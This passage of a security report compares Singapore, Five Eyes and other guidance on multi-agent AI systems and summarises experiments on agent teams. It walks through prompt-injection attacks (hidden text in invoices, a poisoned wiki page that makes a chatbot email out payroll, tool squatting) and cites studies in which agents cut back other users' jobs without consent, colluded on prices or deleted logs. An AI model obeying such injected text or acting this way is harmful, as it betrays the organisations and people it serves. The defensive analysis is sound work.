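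Parallel branches cause a similar problem when their results are combined. According to the discussion paper, one tainted subtask can corrupt the combined result if nothing validates the parts first. For example, suppose three agents each score a payment for signs of fraud and another agent averages the scores. An attacker who misleads one of the scoring agents can pull a suspicious payment below the threshold. Scores of 80, 75 and 70 out of 100 average 75, but if the attacker gets the 80 down to 0, the average falls to about 48. The middle score would fall only from 75 to 70, so it would be safer to use than the average, at least while the attacker controls just one agent.

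It is especially hard to keep untrusted data out of a fraud detection system. A bank could limit Onboarder to a few reliable registers, but a fraud detector has to examine material from fraudsters, some of whom will try to manipulate the detector. Attempts are almost certain, so the system's likelihood score should reflect how often attacks succeed.

### Scores without measurements

In both risk tables, the controls lower only the likelihood of a threat, not its impact. These reductions are assumptions, since nobody tested them by attacking Onboarder with and without the controls and comparing how often the attacks succeeded. This is understandable in a teaching example, but a company that copies the scores for its own system would be claiming protection it has not tested.

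The step from "Possible" to "Rare" can be large. Suppose a bank takes "Possible" to mean one successful attack every two years and "Rare" to mean one every fifty. The controls would have to stop 96% of attacks. Two controls that each stop 80% would do this if they failed independently, because 20% of 20% is 4%. But if half the attacks that pass one control also pass the other, 10% get through, which is one every twenty years.

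Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 4% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes twenty has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The discussion paper cites NIST's recommendation to test agents with repeated hijacking attempts and to score the risk of each task separately. A bank could use such tests to replace the Addendum's assumed reductions with measured ones.

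Leaving the impact unchanged is harder to justify. The discussion paper advises organisations to accept that agents which read untrusted data may be hijacked, and to reduce the risk from whatever the agents then do. This is largely advice about impact. The bank could set a low transfer limit on every new account for its first month, so that a wrongly approved client could do less damage. Many organisations already do something similar when they introduce agents, giving them read-only access at first and adding narrow write permissions as the agents prove reliable.

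If the Addendum's tables included such measures, an owner could see which controls make an attack less likely and which reduce the harm it does. Without them, a manager who sees only the final rating for the poisoned database would learn that the risk is low, but not that a successful attack would still be severe.

### The missing row

Surprisingly, neither risk table in the Addendum's two multi-agent examples has a row for a forged or poisoned message between agents, and neither applies control 3.4, which covers authentication between agents. The Addendum explains that it does not repeat threats from the first case study. That is a good reason to leave out a threat that works the same way in every system, such as a stolen administrator password, but the effect of a false message depends on which agents a system has and what each does with the message, so an owner cannot reuse the score from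 another system.

Onboarder would need separate rows for forged and poisoned messages, because the defences differ. An intruder in the bank's network might forge a message by sending "identity confirmed" in the name of the agent that checks identity documents. Authentication between agents would stop this, and a tester could check it with a key the bank has not approved. A poisoned message comes from the genuine agent, which sends "identity confirmed" because a document misled it. Authentication would not help, but the bank could compare the name and date of birth with an official register before the next agent continued.

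The likelihood scores would also differ, because a forger needs access to the bank's network, while anyone who can apply for an account can submit a misleading document. A single row for "attacks on messages" would hide this difference and might lead the bank to spend money on certificates when applicants posed the greater danger.

### When a loop marks every agent

The examples also don't include several agents in a loop. Onboarder is linear, ScamSeer branches, and the Addendum's level 3 example appears to have a single agent. Yet taint tracing is hardest in systems with loops. NVIDIA calls it "almost intractable" for level 3 systems in general, because a loop can carry untrusted data to any other component.

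To see why, suppose the invoice system is changed slightly so that four agents do the work. A contract agent reads the company's own archive, an invoice reader opens the invoice, a comparison agent compares their reports, and a payment agent pays. The comparison agent may ask the contract agent follow-up questions.

| Step | Event | Agents marked as untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contract agent reports the agreed price and the supplier's account number | None |
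| 2 | The invoice reader opens the invoice | Invoice reader |
| 3 | The invoice reader reports to the comparison agent | Invoice reader, comparison agent |
| 4 | The comparison agent asks the contract agent to look for an amended contract | Invoice reader, comparison agent, contract agent |
| 5 | The comparison agent orders the payment | All four |

Without step 4, the contract agent would stay unmarked, and the payment software could safely take the account number from its report. Step 4 marks the contract agent because the hidden text in the invoice might lead the comparison agent to ask it for "the amended contract with the new bank details, as follows", and the contract agent might repeat the attacker's account number in its answer. When all four agents are marked on the diagram, the engineer seems to learn from it only that nothing is safe.

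The order of events is more informative. The contract agent made its first report before anyone opened the invoice, so ordinary software can save the account number at step 1 and refuse any later change. Untrusted data reaches the contract agent only through the comparison agent's question. If that question can contain only a contract number, and software checks that the number belongs to this supplier, the loop remains but an attacker can use it only to choose among the supplier's genuine contracts.

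Tracing in the running system would give a more favourable result than the diagram. If the comparison agent asks a question about only one invoice in ten, the contract agent stays clean for the other nine, provided it starts each invoice with an empty memory. The company could let those nine payments through and send only the tenth to a person.

Even if all agents stay marked, they do not all need the same protection, because only the payment agent can move money. For level 3 systems, NVIDIA recommends cleaning untrusted data when an agent retrieves it and, if possible, taint tracing. If neither is possible, a person should approve every use of a sensitive tool. At 300 payments a day and one minute each, this would take a clerk five hours a day, and the clerk would probably read the requests less carefully as the day went on.

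### What the agency and FAR.AI consider unsolved

The agency's website dates the discussion paper, *Securing Agentic AI*, to 24 October 2025, and FAR.AI lists it a day earlier. *Securing Agentic AI* argues that conventional security controls are necessary but not sufficient. Its clearest example is a staff chatbot that uses a company's wiki to answer questions. An attacker edits a wiki page about setting up laptops and adds hidden text telling the chatbot to email out last month's payroll file whenever someone asks about payroll. Later, an employee asks how to view a payslip on a laptop, and the chatbot sends the file. The firewall does not react because the chatbot used a legitimate email tool with valid credentials.

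The model cannot be relied on to resist such instructions, so conventional controls are still needed in other parts of the system, such as checks on the data an agent reads or human review of its decisions. According to the discussion paper, older security models also assume central control and predictable failures, while control in agentic systems is spread across orchestration software, tools and the goals that users set. Sometimes it is also spread across companies, for example when a customer rents an agent as an online service.

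Several of the open problems are worse with more than one agent. Agents still lack reliable schemes for identity and delegation. The discussion paper mentions SAGA, a research design in which a central registry and cryptographic tokens govern access between agents, but says standard protocols and reference architectures are still needed. Agents can also call other agents, so a weakness can spread along a chain in ways that are hard to trace.

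An agent can also respond differently to the same input, which makes it hard for investigators to replay an attack or show that a repair worked. An attack that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, even if nothing has improved. A company that sees ten failures after changing its system may therefore think too soon that it has solved the problem. In a chain of agents, each one can vary, so an investigator may need many more attempts to reproduce the original sequence.

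Plans for containing a misbehaving agent, undoing its work or shutting it down in stages are also in early development. An agent's work is hardest to undo when other agents have already acted on it. The company in the invoice example could restore an earlier version of a supplier's record but could not recall money that had left the bank.

There is also no agreed way to measure a running system's "agency risk", which covers how likely someone is to manipulate an agent and how far the damage would spread. This gap affects the Addendum's method, which asks owners to score likelihood and impact. A shared measure would let the bank compare its estimate for Onboarder with results from similar systems. Without one, two banks could give the same system different scores, and an auditor would have little basis for choosing between them.

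Responsibility is also unclear, especially when agents from different companies work together, because there are no common standards for authentication, logging or accountability. If a repair shop's agent orders the wrong part because a supplier's agent misread a catalogue, each company may have only part of the record, and neither may be able to tell which agent made the mistake.

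## Singapore's IMDA: governance of agents that act on one another

In Singapore, guidance on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes comes mainly from IMDA, the regulator for information technology and media. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It covers both security and harm that no attacker causes, and it sets requirements for people as well as software.

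The framework's advice on systems of several agents is most specific about identity and permissions. Two experiments from autumn 2026 support its advice to test agents together but cast doubt on using agents to check one another. Neither tested the framework's advice on human responsibility, the part that most distinguishes it from a security document.

### Two versions in four months

Josephine Teo, who heads Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), announced version 1.0 of the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework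 For Agentic AI*.

Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and a small update on 5 June added a case study from the drug company MSD. For systems of several agents, these were the main additions:

- a section on systemic and multi-agent risks
- two new factors in the risk assessment: how complex the system is, and whether an outside party provides or operates the agent
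- advice on reviewing changes, because a small change to one agent can affect the others
- advice on when to build a limit into software and when to rely on written instructions to the model

IMDA also added ways to notice that human reviewers have stopped paying attention, and its list of changes includes 15 case studies.

Version 1.5 still appears to be the current one. The latest update in the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, which an IMDA subsidiary maintains, dates from May 2026. A revision seems likely, because CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that a senior minister of state said in October that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for agents. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that another senior minister of state told Parliament in November that Singapore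 was working on safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and international partners.

The framework has four dimensions. Organisations should assess and limit the risks before they start, make humans meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help end users to use agents responsibly.

### Harm without an attacker

Security documents usually start with an attacker, but IMDA also considers systems that fail without one, while every agent does its job. In one of its examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. The first agent can therefore promise a customer a refund that the second one blocks.

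IMDA describes sequential systems, swarms and supervisor systems. In a supervisor system, such as the invoice system with its orchestrator, one agent calls on specialised agents as if they were tools. IMDA does not consider any one arrangement right for every task. A task with clear steps suits a sequential system, while open-ended work such as brainstorming may benefit from a swarm.

Some familiar risks get worse when agents interact. The agents act too fast for a person to step in, and an early mistake can grow. For example, an invented inventory figure can lead later agents to order far too much or too little. Agents also share memory and intermediate results, so sensitive data can end up in a log or with a less secure agent.

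Other risks may be new in kind, although IMDA cautions that researchers are still studying how far this is true:

- **Agent sprawl:** the organisation creates agents without central management, and older agents may not communicate well with newer ones.
- **Miscoordination:** agents on the same task interpret the user's intent differently and work towards different goals.
- **Conflict:** agents have goals that clash, as in the refund example.
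- **Collusion:** pricing agents at rival companies observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to.
- **Emergent behaviour:** the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents, so tests of each agent alone cannot predict what the group will do.

For example, if each agent can respond to a situation in ten ways, three agents have 1,000 possible combinations of responses and six have a million.

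IMDA gives the least practical help on collusion. It names the risk but does not give a control aimed at it, which is degree 1 on the four-degree scale. When agents collude, each company sees only its own agent, which is doing what the company wants, and the harm falls on customers.

### Whose authority an agent has

The Addendum from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency includes a permission check on every request but does not specify whose permission counts. IMDA comes closer to doing so, advising as a rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves, and that the organisation should record each delegation. Under this rule, an employee who may approve invoices up to 10,000 euros could not authorise the payment agent to pay 18,400 euros.

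The rule leaves a gap because IMDA also allows an agent to have fixed permissions based on its role. The payment agent's role lets it release any sum, without an employee having given it that power. A company could therefore follow the rule's wording and still pay 18,400 euros at the request of an employee with a lower limit. To prevent this, the payment software would also have to check the employee's limit, as under the Addendum.

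IMDA advises that an agent's authority should generally be limited in scope, expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and be non-transferable. For example, an orchestrator could not pass its rights to a payment agent, so rights would not build up along a chain of agents. This rule is harder to apply when agents create other agents during a job, because each new agent starts with no rights and some other program or person has to issue them. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty with such cases and with agents that act for several people who have different permissions.

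IMDA says each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and that the organisation should issue all identities from one central system. It would tie each identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If the responsible party is another agent, someone has to follow the chain until it reaches a person. Otherwise a company could register two agents as each other's supervisor, and no person would be responsible if a payment went wrong.

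IMDA recommends structured formats, such as typed function calls, instead of free text for messages between agents. A typed function call works like a form with fixed fields, so it is one way to apply the stricter kind of sanitising discussed with the Addendum. However, it keeps the attacker's account number out of a payment order only if the form has no field for an account number.

The table grades the recommendations that concern more than one agent.

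| Recommendation | Degree | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A unique, cryptographically verifiable identity for each agent | 3 (mechanism) | Identity |
| One central system that issues and tracks identities | 3 (mechanism) | Identity |
| Authority that expires and is non-transferable | 4 (test) | Authority |
| No permissions for an agent beyond those of the user who grants them | 4 (test) | Authority |
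| Typed function calls instead of free text | 3 (mechanism) | Content |
| Limits on shared memory | 2 (control) | Content |
| Procedures to take a faulty agent offline | 2 (control) | Spread of failures |
| Review of changes to an agent, according to risk | 2 (control) | Spread of failures |
| Logs of exchanges between agents that nobody can delete | 3 (mechanism) | Reconstruction |
| Contract terms and disclosures from outside providers | 2 (control) | Other organisations |

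A tester can present an expired authorisation, or one that belongs to a different agent, and check whether the system refuses it. Guidance to "limit shared memory" is harder to test because there is no obvious point at which a system fails.

### Three agents at PwC and 26 at Stability Solutions

PwC Singapore uses three coordinated agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports. They work mostly in sequence, with loops when the system needs more material or a different structure. The case study in IMDA's framework divides responsibility among four groups of people:

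- The use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate need, and remains accountable for its responsible use.
- The technology risk team advises on controls, access rights and data sources.
- The AI Factory, PwC's development team, builds and monitors the system and manages updates, including changes of model.
- Subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

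PwC thus applies IMDA's advice on dividing responsibility within an organisation, reviewing changes and requiring human approval. The case study does not describe separate identities for the three agents, the format of their messages or tests of the agents working together. One team builds all three, so that team is clearly responsible for repairing a fault in a hand-over. Responsibility would be less clear if the finance department had built the orchestrator and a vendor had supplied the payment agent. PwC's agents also produce only a draft, which a specialist reads before it has any effect, whereas a payment would go through without review unless the company added that step.

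By default, MSD confines agents built into an outside vendor's products to that vendor's platform. This restriction prevents some useful work across platforms, but it is easy to test and does not require MSD to understand how another company's agent makes decisions.

Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 agents around the clock in almost all parts of its business. It designed the system to access as much information as possible, which helps the agents coordinate but is hard to reconcile with least privilege. Its one public-facing agent, Howard, has a separate memory, and employees vet outside messages before Howard receives them. However, the internal agents choose what goes into Howard's memory, so the protection of trade secrets depends partly on a language model's judgement, although IMDA generally prefers limits that software enforces. The company expects to stop vetting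 messages as Howard becomes more reliable.

### Testing the group

IMDA advises organisations to test agents individually and together. The joint tests should check for competitive behaviour and for effects on the other agents when an attacker has compromised one. In the invoice system, a tester could replace the invoice reader with a program that always reports new bank details, then see whether the system pays out any money. IMDA also recommends testing whole workflows in realistic conditions and repeating the tests with small variations.

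IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* left agents to future work. In October 2026 IMDA released a separate kit for them. It has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026): identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. Testers should examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as the final output. The checks cover the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, its decisions, and whether it stays within its permissions, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026).

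In the white-text attack, the payment agent would pass most of these checks. A tester would have to compare the payment order with the invoice to find the fault, so testing the payment agent alone is not enough, even if the tests follow its steps closely.

### When nine agents do the work of one

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured how far a group can differ from a single agent. They gave the same programming job to one agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. All nine team members ran on the same model. The project manager divided the job into eight parts. In the basic version, the agents could not message one another.

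In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of those 28. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between safety and cost.

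The researchers tested five Anthropic models, running each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught by the agent team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

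These results strongly support testing agents together, because a company that tested only a single agent would have had no warning of the 59-point gap. They also support testing on the actual job, since Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well in a team as alone on sepsis but clearly worse on news.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the main explanation, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than the single agent to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it once they had noticed. Averaged across models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to about 4 when the researchers statistically controlled for these three behaviours.

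That calculation shows an association but does not prove causation. A language model with access to each run's outcome labelled the three behaviours. It had to quote evidence from the transcripts, but the outcome could still have influenced its labels. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

### Remedies that worked and remedies that did not

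Srinivasan and colleagues also tested ways to close the gap. In the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

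In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety document before dividing up the work, and one coder became the safety lead, with the authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single agent's level across the models. In the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

In a further test, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap between the team and the single agent was smaller to begin with. The study used only Anthropic models, so teams built on other companies' models might behave differently.

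These results weaken IMDA's suggestion that agents can monitor other agents. The reviewers in the experiment ran on the same model as the coders and worked inside the team, so an outside monitor on a different model might do better. But before relying on such a monitor, a company should plant some faults and count how many it finds.

The safety lead also conflicts with least privilege. An agent that can change any file can repair faults between modules, but it is also the agent an attacker would most like to control. In the invoice system, a lead with full access could read email and release transfers, a combination the company has deliberately avoided. A safer lead could read everything and stop payments, but not make or alter them. Hidden text might still trick it into missing a bad payment or blocking good ones. The experiment did not test a lead with such limited powers.

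### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

The nine agents had the same goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four environments and normally ran each scenario 20 times per set-up. In one set-up, a single coordinator served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could communicate. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models tested.

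| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user | A remedy for the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to maximise and rank by value: better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for software changes before a release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | A lead, a known priority order and an early decision to drop one change: 97%, in a few runs |
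| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Three added instructions: 95% |
| Group order or booking | A user's specific request honoured | About twice as often as the team | About half the coordinator's rate | No checkout with unread messages: 73% of failed runs succeeded, against 45% on a plain rerun |

The experiment supports IMDA's warnings about miscoordination and conflict. As groups in the computing task grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The researchers used a language model to judge whether there was consent and did not check its judgements against human ones.

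More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other directly succeeded more often than those that could, 81% against 70% in the runs that allow a direct comparison. The agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, which may have been enough.

In the group bookings, the user's request reached the agent that completed the order in 94 to 99% of completed runs, but at the time of the order, the model's input included the request in only 47 to 67% of those runs. Someone reading only a log of sent messages could wrongly conclude that the model had the request when it placed the order. IMDA recommends logging exchanges between agents, and this result suggests that the log should also record the input each agent's model had when it acted.

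The evidence for IMDA's preference for limits in software over written instructions is mixed. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the booking agents written rules against overriding one another, the Claude teams improved but overrides continued. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages worked much better than running the task again. In the clinic, however, written instructions were enough for the team to outperform the coordinator. The difference may be that an agent can follow "do not put an urgent patient on a waitlist" whenever it reads it, but cannot consider a message that has not reached it.

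The results do not mean that companies should replace separate agents with one coordinator, because the coordinator received every user's request directly. The comparison therefore changes both the number of agents and how much each one knows. A coordinator for sixteen researchers also acts for sixteen people with possibly different permissions, a case that IMDA considers difficult for current identity systems. If the users work for different companies, there may be nobody who can appoint a coordinator or a lead.

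### What IMDA's advice still lacks evidence for

Neither experiment included an outside attacker, and neither tested identities, expiring permissions or limits on shared memory. The bookings would suit a test of IMDA's advice on structured messages, because researchers could replace the free-text requests with a form and count how many users still got what they asked for. Agent sprawl would take longer to study, since it develops over months as an organisation adds and forgets agents.

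Joint tests can be expensive. Each run of one scenario from *Worse Together*, with Opus 5 and separate agents, processed an average of about 46 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so twenty runs would take more than 900 million. A company with three agents and a four-message workflow would need far fewer, but the number rises quickly as agents exchange more messages.

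IMDA's advice on human accountability is also untested. Srinivasan and colleagues gave responsibility to an agent, while IMDA gives it to people, whose attention can fade.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. These numbers can be hard to interpret, because a clerk who approves 99% of an agent's payments may be inattentive, or 99% of the payments may be correct. A company could find out by adding a few invoices with known errors and counting how many the clerk stops.

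## The Five Eyes agencies: Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other agencies: CISA and the NSA in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026) announced the 28-page guidance on 1 May. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* describes it as the third in a series, after the joint guides of 2023 and 2024 on AI systems in general.

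The six agencies consider failures that no attacker causes, as IMDA does, and recommend technical controls, as Singapore's Cyber Security Agency does. They explain well how problems spread through a group of agents. Some of their advice on identity and permissions is precise enough to test, but their advice on the content of messages is mostly general.

The agencies wrote the guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry. They label each main group of recommendations with its most likely readers: developers, who build agents; vendors, who sell them; or operators, who run them. The company in the invoice example could be both developer and operator, or buy the payment agent from a vendor and only operate it.

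### Low-risk tasks first

The agencies mainly advise organisations to start small, using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and extending the agents' freedom in stages. Agents should never have broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency. The agencies also suggest considering simpler options, such as dropping a low-value process.

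A strict reading of this advice rules out the payment agent, because a bank transfer is hard to reverse. The company could still have the other two agents prepare each payment and a clerk release the money.

The agencies' own recommendations go beyond this limit. They advise having several agents and a person approve "high stakes actions", a safeguard that an organisation with only low-risk agents would never need. Presumably they expect some organisations to exceed the limit. They tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but give no threshold at which a task stops being low-risk.

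When a system has several agents, the rating also has to cover them in combination. The invoice reader looks low-risk on its own because it can't move money, but the payment agent relies on its report to decide whether to pay. A company that rated each agent separately could approve the invoice reader for a pilot, then connect it to the payment agent a year later without rating it again.

### Five kinds of risk

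The agencies divide the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from agents with more access than they need, and from attackers who steal an agent's identity.
- Design and configuration risks exist before the system starts work. Examples are weak separation between agents and a permission check that runs only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its developers did not intend. An agent with the goal of keeping a system running might disable security updates because they require a restart.
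- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world.
- Accountability risks make it hard to find out what caused an action.

The agencies discuss connected agents mainly under structural risk, but also in the other categories. For example, they warn under privilege that an attack on one agent can harm every agent that trusts it. A team that read only the pages on structural risk would miss this warning.

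Each of the five risk categories has an invented scenario, and four of the scenarios involve several agents. The behaviour risk scenario has a single agent, which installs security updates and also deletes firewall logs because an insider slips that request into the same instruction.

### The procurement agent and the support desk

The scenario for privilege risk goes like this:

1. An organisation has an agent handle purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when the agent first goes into use.
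2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's results and trust its actions without checking them.
3. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses, and thereby gains the agent's privileges.
4. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off.
5. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays discovery.

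This agent combines the access that the invoice company has split between its invoice reader and its payment agent. Checking permissions on every request would not have helped much, because the organisation had allowed the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The organisation needed to give the agent less access from the start.

The agencies do not say what happens to the other agents in their example. These agents trust the procurement agent, but the attacker does all the damage through the procurement agent itself. The invoice system shows how such trust could lead to further damage. Suppose an attacker raises a price in the contract archive and then sends an invoice at the new price. The invoice reader correctly reports that the two documents agree, and the orchestrator and payment agent then do their jobs correctly too. The attacker has not tampered with any of these three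 agents, and each of their messages is accurate about what it describes.

The scenario for design and configuration risk involves a support desk agent that sorts customers' requests and looks up their accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without a thorough review and gives it broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over this component, the agent still relies on saved permission decisions, so it can use sensitive account functions without the new check that each use should require. The agent is poorly isolated from the billing and refund agents, so the attacker moves on to them.

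Checking permissions again on each request, as in the Singapore Addendum, could stop the attacker from using the account functions. Separating the agents could stop the attacker from reaching refunds even if that check failed.

### How a small fault becomes an attack

The structural scenario begins without an attacker. Some agents plan, some retrieve information and others carry out actions. They work closely together, delegating tasks and choosing tools by themselves with few checks.

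1. A small fault in the orchestration makes the agents plan the same work again and again, and hand each other vague subtasks.
2. The number of messages and tool calls grows until the system runs short of resources.
3. Parts of the system fail. Some agents invent results, and later agents accept them as true.
4. An agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool from another company.
5. The tool sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises a second agent.
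6. Because the agents trust each other's messages, false information spreads, and the attack reaches sensitive documents.

The second step can happen quickly. If every vague subtask leads to two more, the tenth round alone has 1,024 of them.

Several recommendations could break this chain. Rate limits could interrupt the repeated planning. A list of approved tools and versions would block an unknown malicious tool, but not an approved one with the wrong settings. The advice is weakest at the third step, where the agents begin to treat each other's invented output as fact. The agencies recommend confirming critical parts of an output against multiple sources. They do not explain which parts are critical or what counts as a separate source, so two agents that repeat the same invented figure could be mistaken for two sources.

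The agencies also briefly describe other structural risks. In a "sponge attack", an attacker makes the system use up its computing power, memory or paid calls. In "squatting", an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name. An orchestrator looking for a parts supplier's agent, for example, might find the attacker's instead. An attacker on the network might also read, alter, repeat or forge messages between agents.

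The agencies recommend consensus, but under the heading "Rogue agents" they also warn that one compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus mechanisms. In the earlier vote among three invoice readers with independent error rates of 5%, the majority was wrong about 0.7% of the time. If an attacker controls one reader, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two makes a mistake, which happens almost 10% of the time.

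### When nobody can explain a payment

In the accountability scenario, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the result is wrong. Each agent has made only a small part of the decision, and separate logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to find the cause or assign responsibility.

The agencies recommend a unified log of all interactions between agents. They also advise keeping agents in enclaves (closed-off environments) without write access to logs, so that a compromised agent cannot delete evidence. In the invoice system, the software around each agent would therefore have to write the log entries.

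The agencies do not specify what a log entry should contain. A company could collect all the messages in one place without recording which led to which, and an investigator would then have to guess the connections from the timestamps. The booking experiment by Paliskara and colleagues points to another gap, since a message can reach an agent and still be missing from the model's input when the agent acts. The agencies partly cover this by recommending that operators monitor memory use, tool calls and internal reasoning as well as inputs and outputs. They acknowledge that such logs get very large and repetitive.

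### The recommendations on several agents

The four main groups of advice contain 108 bullet points. The table lists the recommendations that concern several agents, including two from an appendix on basic security, and shows each one's grade on the four-degree scale.

| Problem | Recommendation | Heading in the guidance | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A cryptographic identity with its own keys for each agent | Identity management | 3 |
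| Identity | Mutual TLS for all calls between agents | Identity management | 3 |
| Identity | No access for agents or keys missing from the registry | Identity management | 4 |
| Identity | Regular comparison of the registry with the agents actually running | Identity management | 3 |
| Identity | A fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call | Privileges and authentication | 4 |
| Identity | Proof that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code | Privileges and authentication | 3 |
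| Authority | Separate roles such as orchestrator, reader and actuator | Manage third-party components | 2 |
| Authority | No changes by agents to their own privileges | Manage third-party components | 4 |
| Authority | Expiry times and recorded grant chains for delegation | Manage third-party components | 3 |
| Authority | A central check of identity and permission on each request | Privileges and authentication | 3 |
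| Authority | Extra rights for a subtask that end with the subtask | Appendix A | 3 |
| Content | Strict boundaries and controls at handoffs | Defence in depth | 2 |
| Content | Signed commands and integrity checks on task definitions | Privileges and authentication | 3 |
| Content | Integrity and freshness checks on messages | Appendix A | 3 |
| Content | References to the origin of key information | Accountability | 2 |
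| Content | Agents that validate each other's outputs | Validate outputs | 2 |
| Content | A second agent that checks new tasks against policy | Guardrails and constraints | 2 |
| Content | Approval by several agents, plus a person when the stakes are high | Manage third-party components | 2 |
| Spread of failures | Isolation, with high-risk agents in separate domains | Isolation | 2 |
| Spread of failures | Automatic limits on permissions after unexpected behaviour | Manage third-party components | 3 |
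| Spread of failures | Trust scores that fall after anomalies | Privileges and authentication | 3 |
| Spread of failures | Tests with and without other agents, and simulated attacks on groups | Appropriate evaluation; Red teaming | 2 |
| Reconstruction | A unified log of all interactions between agents | Accountability | 3 |
| Reconstruction | No write access to logs for agents | Isolation | 4 |
| Other organisations | Trusted sources and a registry for third-party components | Manage third-party components | 3 |

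None of the four recommendations that reach degree 4 concerns message content or the spread of failures. The two recommendations on content that reach degree 3 help a recipient detect forged, altered or old messages, but not a false message from the genuine sender, which is what the white-text invoice produces.

The advice is harder to use because the agencies sort risks by type and recommendations by stage of work, and do not link the two. An engineer worried about forged messages has to combine advice from "Identity management", "Privileges and authentication" and the appendix. The rules on roles, consensus and delegation appear under "Manage third-party components", although they apply just as much to agents that one team has built.

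### Proof, delegation and roles

The agencies recommend mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", which means that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS does not achieve this. Both sides protect the messages with shared keys, so a company that relied on mutual TLS alone could not prove who sent an order. The signed commands that the agencies recommend elsewhere can provide that proof, as long as only the orchestrator has its private key.

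The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running expected and unmodified code, but Singapore's Cyber Security Agency acknowledges that cryptographic attestation for language models does not exist. The two positions are compatible if "code" means the ordinary program around the model, which a chip can check. However, the invoice reader's code does not change when white text misleads it, so a successful check proves little about what the agent will do next.

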